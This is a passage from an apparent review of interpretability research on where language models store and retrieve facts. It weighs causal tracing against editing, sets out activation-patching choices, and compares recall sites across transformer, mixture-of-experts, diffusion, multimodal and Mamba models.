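Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which has no practical use but closely resembles causal tracing, since the goal of both is to recover the right answer from a noisy subject. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the trace to choose the layer.

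### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

An edit might succeed at a layer that had nothing to do with the original fact. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, demonstrated this for truthfulness, using Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier work had picked out the 16 heads whose outputs best allowed a classifier to tell true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to those outputs. The same procedure had a much smaller effect on 16 random heads, which seemed like strong evidence that the chosen heads had a special role in truthfulness.

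Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. The random heads now worked about as well as the chosen ones, and both did nearly as well as training the output weights of all the heads. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five were each enough on their own, and none of those five had stood out in the classifier test. Truthfulness is a broad tendency, so the result may not apply to single facts. But ROME also searches for an output vector that produces the new answer, and a good enough search may find one at many layers.

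Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe one way this can happen. Some experiments patch only one direction of a state instead of the whole vector, which can activate a normally dormant pathway. Suppose a state has two entries. The first is 1 for landmarks in Seattle and −1 for landmarks in Paris, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, although later layers would raise the logit of "Seattle" if it were positive. Patching the direction (1, 1) from a Seattle prompt, with state (1, 0), into a Paris prompt, with state (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). The model then outputs "Seattle", even though neither entry normally affects its output. Replacing the whole vector would have had no effect. Makelov and colleagues link this effect to rank-one edits such as ROME's, and offer it as an explanation for the mismatch between tracing and editing.

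### What defenders of localisation can reply

Hase and colleagues don't conclude that causal tracing is useless. It drew attention to the MLPs at the last subject token, where ROME's edits also work best. In their view, tracing shows where a model's states carry information about a fact, while editing shows where an intervention can best change the output, so the two can identify different locations without either being wrong. This view preserves tracing as a method, but it also means that a successful edit no longer counts as evidence for the location that tracing found.

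They also suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so. An edit to one layer could then override what five or ten others had contributed. They found this idea somewhat surprising, since later layers should depend on the right input from earlier ones. Lad and colleagues found that models tolerate swapped layers, which makes the idea more plausible, at least for the middle layers.

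Another possible reply is that the trace of a single fact is too noisy to predict anything. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The first and last prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so a decoder-only model has identical states at "Tower" for both. The difference between layers 16 and 20 must therefore come from the rest of the sentence or from the random noise. Errors of this size would hide a real relationship between tracing and editing, but they would also make the trace of one fact a poor guide to where the model stores it.

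Average tracing effects support localisation more, though not consistently. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at layers and words with larger average tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing layer by layer in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked in layers above those with the strongest tracing effects. Two other methods of locating the fact agreed with tracing in Dream, so a tracing error is unlikely to explain the low correlation.

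### How the method changes the map

The map that tracing produces also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt and measures the effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied these choices on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. They corrupted the prompt either by adding noise to the subject, as Meng and colleagues had done, or by swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower.

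Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16 when the subject was corrupted with noise, but a barely visible one when it was swapped for another subject. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers were restored at once. For some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, however, swapping gave the more concentrated result. Still, the best-known evidence for retrieval in the middle layers came from using noise, which gives the sharper peak for facts.

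Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disturbs more than the model's information about the subject, because such inputs never occurred in training. They tested this on the two-name circuit in GPT-2 small. On normal prompts, 58% of the name movers' attention went to "Mary". When the second "John" was swapped for "Mary", which made "John" the right answer, the name movers attended to "John" just as they had to "Mary". When noise replaced the second "John", 26% of their attention went to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the logit difference after a swap but only about half after noise, so the noise had evidently damaged other parts of the circuit too.

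Measuring probability instead of the logit difference makes strong effects look even stronger. Suppose there are two candidate answers, and the corrupted prompt leaves the right one 4 logits behind. Restoring one state adds 4 to its logit, which raises its probability from 2% to 50%. Restoring another adds 2, which raises it only to 12%. The first effect is twice as large as the second in logits, but almost five times as large in probability.

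This affects which token seems to matter. The table shows the total MLP effect at the last subject token divided by the total at the middle tokens of the name.

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption method and logit difference as the metric, the middle of the subject's name mattered more than its end. Attention knockout experiments still provide separate evidence that the last subject token matters, but the MLPs' role at that token looks less exclusive than the original traces suggested.

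Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. After a swap, GPT-2 small gave the original name a probability of only 3%, so a negative name mover could lower it by at most three percentage points. Probability missed head 11.10 for this reason, but the logit difference detected it. The results also depend on which words are corrupted. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they corrupted the first two names instead.

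Finally, they compared the effect of restoring several MLP layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect on probability, as in the original study, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum for windows of three, five and ten layers. The single-layer effects had only a weak peak at layer 15. The joint effect can exceed the sum if the layers depend on one another, or if restoring them together stops corrupted information from passing through. In either case, the peak is an effect of the whole window and can't be attributed to a single layer in the middle of it.

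Zhang and Nanda recommend using swapped prompts, measuring the logit difference, and testing single layers before windows of several layers. Hase and colleagues had used noise, probability and windows of five layers, so traces made in the recommended way might better predict how well an edit works. They got the same result with other window sizes and with a method that sets states to zero, but neither check replaces a test with swapped subjects.

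### Sufficient states and necessary ones

Even a perfect trace would show only that a restored state is sufficient. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that researchers often describe such a result as "the" mechanism, although other components might have worked just as well. Testing whether a state is necessary requires corrupting it in a clean run.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with a small circuit in which components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. The table shows which components have an effect when patched one at a time.

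| How C works | Clean state into corrupted run | Corrupted state into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both A and B | C only | A, B and C |
| Needs either A or B | A, B and C | C only |

Causal tracing corresponds to the middle column. If two MLP layers must both contribute before "Seattle" becomes available, restoring either alone will have no effect, so the trace will show neither. This might be one reason single layers had such small effects in GPT-2 XL. If either layer is enough, the trace will show both, but corrupting only one in a clean run will have no effect.

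A second example from Heimersheim and Nanda is the phrase "Nobel Peace Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's output. An experimenter who only restored states would therefore place the whole computation in the neuron's layer, even though the answer depends equally on the head.

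### Knowledge neurons

Some researchers have tried to locate facts more precisely than a layer. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for single MLP neurons that express a fact in BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, they scored each neuron by

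score = w × ∫ P′(αw) dα, with α from 0 to 1

where w is the neuron's normal activation and P′ is the rate at which the probability of "Dublin" changes with that activation. They kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one and did so for most of the differently worded prompts about the same fact. This left about four neurons per fact. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none.

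Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The 29% drop is less impressive given how the neurons were selected. The formula varies only one neuron, so the integral equals the probability at the neuron's normal activation minus the probability at zero. The method therefore selects neurons that lower the probability when zeroed individually, and zeroing several together can be expected to lower it too.

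A test on text from the web is more independent. Averaged over many facts, the neurons' activation was 0.485 in passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the answer masked. It was 0.019 in passages that mentioned only the subject. Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' values and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

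Dai and colleagues found most knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers, whereas Meng and colleagues had placed facts in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The two studies looked at different positions in different models, which could easily explain the different depths. Dai and colleagues scored neurons at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, while Meng and colleagues found their early site at the subject's name. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless treats the two results as contradictory.

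A stronger objection, from Niu and colleagues, is that the method finds grammar just as readily as facts. They applied it to the choice between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those" before a noun. It identified one neuron in BERT's layer 9 for every plural pair they tested, and another in layer 10 for most singular ones. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely, but also affected "scattered", which merely tends to occur with plural nouns. The neuron seems to track which words occur together rather than a grammatical rule.

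The effects were also weak. Suppressing the neurons changed the preferred word in at most 5.2% of the grammatical tests. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates of 1.7% to 47.9% for knowledge-neuron edits, depending on the model and dataset. These neurons influence the answer, but the rest of the network usually determines it.

ROME changes the intended answer far more reliably, so Niu and colleagues tested whether its edits behave like knowledge. They confirmed that the edits work in only one direction and found that many don't carry over to synonyms. After one edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

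Part of this dispute is about the word "knowledge". A pattern that links "toothache" to "dentist" is still something the model has learned, and it could be stored in a particular place. The failed edits also don't rule out that the original fact was in the edited weights, since a model might store "tooth pain" or the reverse direction separately. The causal traces are more of a problem for localisation. Niu and colleagues found no clear division between an early MLP site and a late attention site when they traced grammatical choices, and many facts didn't show one either. They report the same result for averaged traces.

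### Why ablation understates a component

When a component is removed from a model, the layers above may compensate, so removal is an imperfect test of whether the model needs that component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this compensation in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla.

*The Hydra Effect* measures the importance of each layer in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what a layer adds to the top token's logit, as in direct logit attribution. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on an unrelated prompt and all later layers are recomputed. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt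 later layers. The two measures agreed well only near the final layers.

Two effects of the ablation explain the gap. When the researchers ablated attention in layer 18 on one prompt, attention in layer 20 contributed more than usual, and some late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less.

| Contribution to the top token's logit | Normal run | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
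| Ablated attention layer | +2.0 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Late MLP | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Total | +1.5 | +0.9 |

The ablated layer contributed 2.0, but removing it has a net effect of only 0.6, because later layers make up for 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues found roughly this much compensation for the middle layers, and their study is the source of the estimate that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. The compensation was incomplete on average, so ablation still detects important components, but it can rank them wrongly. Compensation also distorts comparisons between depths. A layer near the top has few layers above it that could compensate, so its ablation effect is closer to its real contribution than a lower layer's is.

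Like the Pythia models, this model was trained without dropout, so it isn't obvious why it would learn to repair damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would reward a model for having substitutes. The backup name movers in the two-name circuit are a well-studied example of this kind of repair.

Some layers counteract each other even when no component has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, mainly in the first two-thirds of the stack. The cosine similarity between their contributions averaged about −0.2. Interventions in Llama 3.1 8B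 showed that the correction grows with the size of the earlier layer's contribution.

If a layer adds 1.0 to a logit and the next layer normally removes 0.4 of it, ablating the first layer will lower the logit by only 0.6. The smaller figure is arguably the better measure of the first layer's contribution, because the other 0.4 never reached the output. So a gap between direct and total effects can mean either that ablation hides a contribution or that direct attribution counts something a later layer removes. Patrawala and colleagues didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, which much of the work on locating facts relies on.

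### Several paths to the same fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers have to process the subject's name before the model can answer, rather than which layer holds the fact. They used 2,000 facts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). In their main example, the model should continue "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

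Their first operation, called lock, copies the states at "Angela Merkel" after some layer into all higher layers at the same positions, so the higher layers can't develop them further. The rest of the prompt runs as usual and can still attend to the copied states. The name needs no more processing after the lowest layer at which the model still outputs "German" under this operation. On average this was layer 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, though for some facts it was as high as layer 15 or even 20. The averages fit well with the result for the athletes' task in Pythia-2.8B, where the lookup took place in layers 2 to 6.

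The second operation, called isolate, tests whether all the layers below that point are needed. It uses a matching prompt with a different answer, such as one about Bill Gates, for whom the model predicts "English". To isolate layers 4 and 8, the researchers feed the embedding of "Angela Merkel" straight into layer 4 and pass that layer's output straight to layer 8. In the skipped layers, the name's positions hold the states from the Bill Gates prompt, so a later word that attends to the name at layer 5 picks up information about Gates.

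A search then builds a path through the layers, always making the longest jump that keeps the right answer. In the Merkel example, jumping from the embedding to layer 5 produces "English", but jumping to layer 4 keeps the right answer, and the next jump can reach layer 8. Counting the embedding as a step, the average path had 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen. Almost no fact became available after just one layer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single MLP stores each fact.

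The evidence for skipped layers is weaker in Llama than the paper's title suggests. Only 33.1% of Llama's paths skipped any layer, and the average number of layers skipped per path was 0.7. In most cases, Llama needed every layer from the bottom up to the point where the name was ready. In Qwen, 78.6% of paths skipped at least one layer, and the average was 2.0.

Hochman and colleagues next continued the search above that point to see whether higher layers could serve the same function. They found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer, at 9.47 and 10.47 steps, and ended much higher, around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of the facts, the beginning of the first path could also be combined with the end of the alternative one.

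Each layer in a path is necessary for that path to work, but the model may be able to reach the same answer by another path. In that case, neither path is the fact's only location.

The researchers also tested whether the final state of a path contains everything the model needs. The table shows how often the model failed to give the right answer when they changed the states at the name's positions. Positions not mentioned hold the other subject's states, except in the first row, where the path itself runs as before.

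| What they changed | Llama, first path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, first path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other subject's states above the path | 99.5% | 95.0% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Final state above the path only | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |
| Final state in the path's layers and above | 34.5% | 48.3% | 53.2% | 64.6% |
| Final state in every layer | 37.0% | 62.0% | 62.7% | 78.7% |

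The first row shows that the model almost always needs the name's states above the path. The second shows that the name's state is often not enough on its own, even after every step of the path. In Llama, it failed for 44.5% of facts. Later words apparently also collect information from the name at lower layers, before the path is complete. In a separate test that supports this, about half of Llama's first paths needed at least one layer to pass information on to later words. Around 15% of all paths needed this as early as layer 0, which the researchers hadn't expected. However, the lower layers in these tests carried information about the wrong subject, which could have misled the model and caused some failures even if nothing was missing.

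Hochman and colleagues checked whether such misleading information had also shaped the paths. When they filled the skipped layers with earlier states of the right subject instead, the path lengths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended around layers 18 and 21 instead of 14 and 18. So the number of steps seems more reliable than the depth at which an alternative path ends.

They suggest that these findings explain the mismatch reported by Hase and colleagues. If the name must go through several transformations, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary one, whether or not that layer holds the fact. They didn't test this by editing the layers on their paths, and the explanation doesn't seem to cover every case. ROME still worked at layer 25 of GPT-J, far above the depth at which the name was usually ready in Llama or Qwen. If GPT-J is similar, the edit came too late to change a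 necessary step and more likely overwrote a finished state that later attention heads would still use, as Hase and colleagues proposed.

The search doesn't try every combination of layers, so there may be many more paths than it found. Hochman and colleagues found the alternative paths by forcing the model to bypass its usual route, and they say it is unclear whether the higher layers ever process a name this way during a normal run. The paths might just be left over from training.

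## Whether the locations hold across architectures

Most of the evidence for retrieval at the subject's name comes from GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-2.8B. Later models differ from these in training, MLP layer design and sometimes the kind of input they take. Hochman and colleagues also found that a name needs more layers in Qwen3 8B than in Llama 3.1 8B. The early site at the name and the later one at the final position might be features of transformers in general, or only of the models that researchers studied first.

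### Early attention in Qwen

The widest comparison is *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, which covers 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model, R1. For each model, the researchers took 100 facts that it completed correctly and ran three tests at the last token of the subject.

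The first experiment used causal tracing with noise and restored either attention or MLP outputs. In most GPT and Llama models, early MLP layers had the largest effects, as in GPT-2 XL. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, early attention had strong effects, concentrated in the fourth of 28 layers.

The second test, which Meng and colleagues had also used on GPT-2 XL, restored a clean state but kept later attention or MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The table shows how much of the effect disappeared when the researchers severed the layer where each component's effects were most concentrated.

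| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek's version of Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, MLPs matter most in all four models, and Qwen's early attention hardly matters. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the test. If one attention layer can't deliver some information, another may still deliver it, whereas severing an MLP directly interrupts processing at that token.

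They therefore ran a third test, setting the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. Like Geva and colleagues, they measured the share of top-ranked tokens related to the subject, but they had a separate language model judge the matches, so that "bike" would match "bicycle". In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, zeroing the early MLP outputs sharply reduced this share. In Qwen and its DeepSeek version, zeroing the early attention outputs also reduced it sharply. They concluded that these models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

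The three results don't show that Qwen's early attention "stores" facts, because they would also follow if early attention only prepared the name and the MLPs then looked up the facts. Restoring attention would give the MLPs a clean name to work on, severing it after the name is ready would have little effect, and zeroing it would leave the MLPs without a usable name. The related tokens counted in the third test also need not include the right answer.

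The most obvious form of preparation is combining the pieces of a name. In a test on 100 sentences with single-token subjects, which have no pieces to combine, Qwen's early attention still had stronger effects than the GPT models' did. Combining pieces therefore can't be the whole explanation. A head can also change a token's vector by attending to the token's own position.

Several differences in design also fail to explain the pattern:

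- Qwen 2.5 1.5B has wider MLPs than GPT-2 XL, but Llama 3.1 8B has wider ones still and follows the GPT pattern.
- The Qwen models in the comparison have both the fewest attention heads (336) and the most (1,920).
- Llama and Qwen both use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. Sharing alone therefore can't be the cause, which also weakens Venkatesh's explanation for the importance of layer 0 in Qwen's two-name results.
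- Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is closer in size to Qwen's 151,936 than to GPT-2's 50,257.

The remaining possible causes are combinations of these features and differences in training, and the comparison can't separate them. The DeepSeek models generally resemble the models they are based on, so the cause probably predates the extra training on reasoning.

The differences between model families aren't consistent either. GPT-2 Large showed strong early attention effects in the first test, and Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention in the third. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek version of Qwen gave inconsistent results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* traced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for comparison and found that early MLPs had the main effect and early attention a secondary one. Early attention probably matters more in Qwen than in GPT models, but the evidence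 that it replaces the MLPs is weak.

### MLP layers divided into experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each ordinary MLP layer with many small MLPs, called experts. A router selects a few of them for each token and adds up their outputs. Restoring the whole layer's output therefore does not show whether one expert or the selected group was responsible.

In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B. They added noise to the subject, restored outputs at the final position, and measured the logit difference between the right answer and one wrong answer. For each model, they used half of the 256 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and the other half to test the choice.

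| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 128, of which 8 are active | 8, of which 2 are active |
| Chosen layer | 44 of 48 | 19 of 32 |
| Logit difference restored by the layer | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Logit difference restored by the chosen expert | 0.46 | 0.10 |

In Qwen3, a single expert accounts for about half of the layer's effect. Inserting that expert's output from a different fact restored nothing, so its contribution is specific to the fact. Restoring this expert had only a modest effect and never made the right answer the top-ranked token. In Mixtral, the chosen expert on average restored less than the other active expert, but the selected pair together restored 0.30 more than random pairs. Layer 21 also did slightly better than layer 19 in the test half, so Mixtral's site is better described as a band of middle layers.

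Both results concern the final position. Lu and colleagues restored nothing at the subject, so their study can't show whether these models have an early site there. They also restored only expert outputs, so they did not test the role of attention at the final position.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, avoided artificial noise by using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages but not in others. They looked for experts that the router favoured when the answer was right. Switching off about 20 of some 6,000 experts made the models fail in over 40% of cases. The facts that survived may have other routes through the model, or the method may have missed some of the experts involved. The method averages over all tokens and leaves out the first and last five or six layers, so it can't link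 a fact to a particular token position or test for sites in the layers it leaves out.

### Models that attend in both directions

A masked diffusion model fills in masked tokens over several steps, and every position can attend to the whole text. The state at "le" in "Space Needle" can therefore depend on the words that follow, unlike in a decoder-only model.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares two masked diffusion models with decoder-only models of the same size: LLaDA with Llama 3 8B, and Dream with Qwen2.5 7B. Dream's training started from Qwen2.5 7B's weights. The researchers added noise to the subject and measured the probability of the answer at the first masked position. All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention.

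The early site was much weaker in the diffusion models. Across three groups of facts sorted by the model's confidence, peak recovery at this site was 17–31% of the lost probability in LLaDA and 65–86% in Llama. Differences in confidence don't explain the gap. Among facts to which both models in a pair gave about the same probability, LLaDA's peak was still 18–57% as high as Llama's, and Dream's was 41–72% as high as Qwen's. The researchers infer that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions.

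Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, examined processing at the subject's tokens in LLaDA more closely. They masked the subject in the prompt, a kind of input the model was trained on, and then restored groups of outputs at those tokens.

| Restored at the subject | Share of lost probability recovered |
|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 24% |
| MLPs in layers 1–8 | 78% |
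| Both | 94% |

No single MLP layer recovered more than about 3%. The 78% probably overstates what the MLPs do on their own, because their clean outputs already reflect what attention in layer 0 contributed.

To find out what that attention contributes, Guo and colleagues restricted which words the subject could attend to in layer 0. Attending only to the words that express the relation preserved 84% of the layer's effect, while attending only to other parts of the subject's name preserved 21%. The measurements are noisy, but the difference is large. In LLaDA, information about the relation seems to reach the subject before the MLPs look up the fact, so the lookup can be specific to that relation. In Pythia-2.8B, by contrast, much of the combining of subject and relation happened at the final position.

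The information then stays at the subject until about layers 25 to 28 of 32, where it moves to the masked position. The sequence was similar in Dream, with strong early attention effects spread over layers 0 to 5.

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues masked the subject and left the answer visible, as if the model had to name the landmark from "Seattle". The early site moved to the visible answer, so at least in this model, it appears at whichever entity provides the clue. Consistent with this, when the researchers wrote a new fact at both entities, accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22% to 63% in LLaDA and from 20% to 84% in Dream. ROME edits GPT-2 XL only at the subject, and its edits don't carry over to reversed questions.

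### Entities in pictures and speech

Many vision-language models consist of an image encoder attached to an existing language model. A small adapter converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model processes alongside its token embeddings. A picture of the Perito Moreno Glacier therefore enters the same layers as the glacier's written name, but in a different form.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (*Too Late to Recall*, 2025) tested whether this affects factual recall. They showed 14 models pictures and asked a question about each one, such as which country the glacier is in, counting only cases where the model could identify what the picture showed. They then asked the same questions in text, using the language model each was built from where there was one. Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 28% correctly, compared with 44% for its language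 model. Gemma 3 12B, whose training included images from the start, scored 40% with both pictures and text.

The researchers used gradients to estimate the effect of restoring each attention and MLP layer in five of these models. When given written names, the underlying language models had both an early site at the name and a later one at the final position. When given pictures, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept both sites, but the three LLaVA models had only the later one. Venhoff and colleagues argue that LLaVA recognises the entity too late, because the early MLPs that could have supplied "Argentina" have already run by the time a middle layer represents the glacier clearly.

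Classifiers trained to identify the pictured object support this explanation. They did poorly until the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA models but did well throughout in Gemma and Qwen. The classifiers used states at the question's tokens, so they show when information about the picture reached those tokens, which may be later than when it was available at the image's tokens.

For questions that only the language model had answered correctly, the researchers also copied its early MLP outputs for the written name into LLaVA. This corrected 35% of the answers, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. Those outputs may already contain the fact, so the result shows that LLaVA's later layers can use it, but doesn't prove that late recognition caused the errors. Late recognition can also be tested without patching. If it is the problem, letting the model reason in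 writing should help, because the model can then name the entity and process that name from the first layer. Written reasoning raised the score of LLaVA-1.5-13B by 9 percentage points and that of its language model by only 1, but the score of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by 1 point.

The results are less clear for speech. SpiritLM is a version of Llama 2 trained on mixed sequences of text and speech, with speech encoded as discrete sound tokens. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) traced factual recall in SpiritLM with 754 prompts, using synthetic recordings for the spoken version. With text, the traces were nearly identical to those of Llama 2, so the extra training had left both sites in place. With speech, the effects were far weaker and more diffuse, though still detectable around the subject.

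SpiritLM may recognise spoken names too late, as LLaVA seems to do with pictures, but Modica and colleagues did not test this. They mention noise and an imperfect match between speech and text tokens as other possible causes. A spoken name probably also spans more tokens than a written one, in which case restoring the state at one of them would recover less even if the mechanism were the same.

### Models without attention

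Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, has no attention heads or MLP layers. Each of its layers carries information forward through the text in a fixed-size running state and uses a gate to control what passes through.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) traced 400 facts in Mamba-2.8B by swapping each fact's subject for another. It found the same two sites as in GPT models, but no component that worked mainly at the early site, as MLPs do in the similarly sized Pythia-2.8B. ROME could insert facts by editing any of three matrices in a range of early and middle layers.

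Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, adapted attention knockout to two generations of Mamba and compared them with GPT-2 on 672 facts. In all of the models, blocking information from the subject to the final position did the most damage in layers somewhat above the middle of the stack. GPT-2 depended on the words that express the relation, but in very early layers, while Mamba depended on them in later ones. But the method has odd side effects in Mamba. Blocking the final token's own information in the last layers of the first-generation model raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, which Endy and colleagues couldn't explain.

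A model with both attention and a running state may use them for different tasks. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, found that two such models could look up an item from earlier in the prompt using only what attention had stored, but never from the running state alone. The finding concerns items in the prompt, not facts learned in training.

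### Similar sites, different components

The table summarises the studies that measured effects at particular token positions.

| Model type | Signal | Site at the entity | Site at the answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Llama | Probability after noise, and knockout | Early layers, mostly MLPs | Upper layers, mostly attention |
| Qwen 2.5 | Probability after noise, and knockout | Early layers, attention and MLPs | Upper layers, mostly attention |
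| Mixture of experts | Logit difference after noise | Not tested | Layer 44 of 48 (Qwen3), layer 19 of 32 (Mixtral) |
| Masked diffusion | Probability after noise or masking | Early layers, mostly MLPs, with attention in the lowest | Upper layers |
| LLaVA with pictures | Gradient estimate after noise | None found | Middle to late layers |
| Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL with pictures | Gradient estimate after noise | Early layers | Middle to late layers |
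| SpiritLM with speech | Probability after noise | Weak and diffuse | No clear site reported |
| Mamba | Probability after swapping the subject | Early to middle layers, no specialised component | Later layers |

Most of these models, including some without attention, have an early site at the subject and a later one at the answer position. The method guarantees part of this pattern. If the corruption affects only the subject's tokens, restoring all of their states at the input to the first layer must bring back the answer in any model, and so must restoring the final layer's state at the answer position. Strong effects at both ends are therefore weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

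The method doesn't guarantee that attention or MLP layers matter at the entity, and in LLaVA they apparently don't. It also doesn't fix the depth at which information leaves the entity. In LLaDA this happens in about layers 25 to 28, but in Pythia-2.8B, which also has 32 layers, the main head that carried an athlete's sport forward was in layer 16.

The component responsible for the effect at the early site is harder to compare across models, because the studies used different corruptions and measures. These choices changed which locations appeared important even within GPT-2 XL. The evidence for early attention in Qwen comes partly from tracing with noise. Tracing Qwen and Llama with swapped subjects and logit differences, as Zhang and Nanda recommend, would better test whether the two families really differ.

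## Whether harder predictions take more layers

A standard transformer runs every layer for every token, but it could still form an easy prediction in the early layers and change it little in the rest. Gupta and colleagues concluded that models do this, and that harder predictions form in later layers. Csordás and colleagues found that the depth of processing does not depend on how difficult the problem is. The two groups studied similar models but measured different things.

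### When easy and hard words become readable

Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and recorded the earliest layer at which the model's eventual output was the top-ranked token. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20.

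Part of this difference may arise because the lens defaults to very common words in early layers, and later layers overturn most of these guesses. Suppose a lens showed "the" at every layer up to 10, whatever the text. It would be right from layer 1 whenever the model's final output was "the", but could not be right about a noun before layer 11. Nouns would then seem harder to predict even if the first ten layers did nothing to distinguish the two cases. The researchers also recorded the layer after which the final output stays ranked first, with similar results, but a default guess that happens to be right would also stay first from an early layer.

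To check whether the lens itself creates the preference for common words, the researchers retrained it with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. The lens also gives each token about the same average probability as the model's final output does, but a lens with almost no information about the text would do the same. These tests also don't show that later layers use the early guesses.

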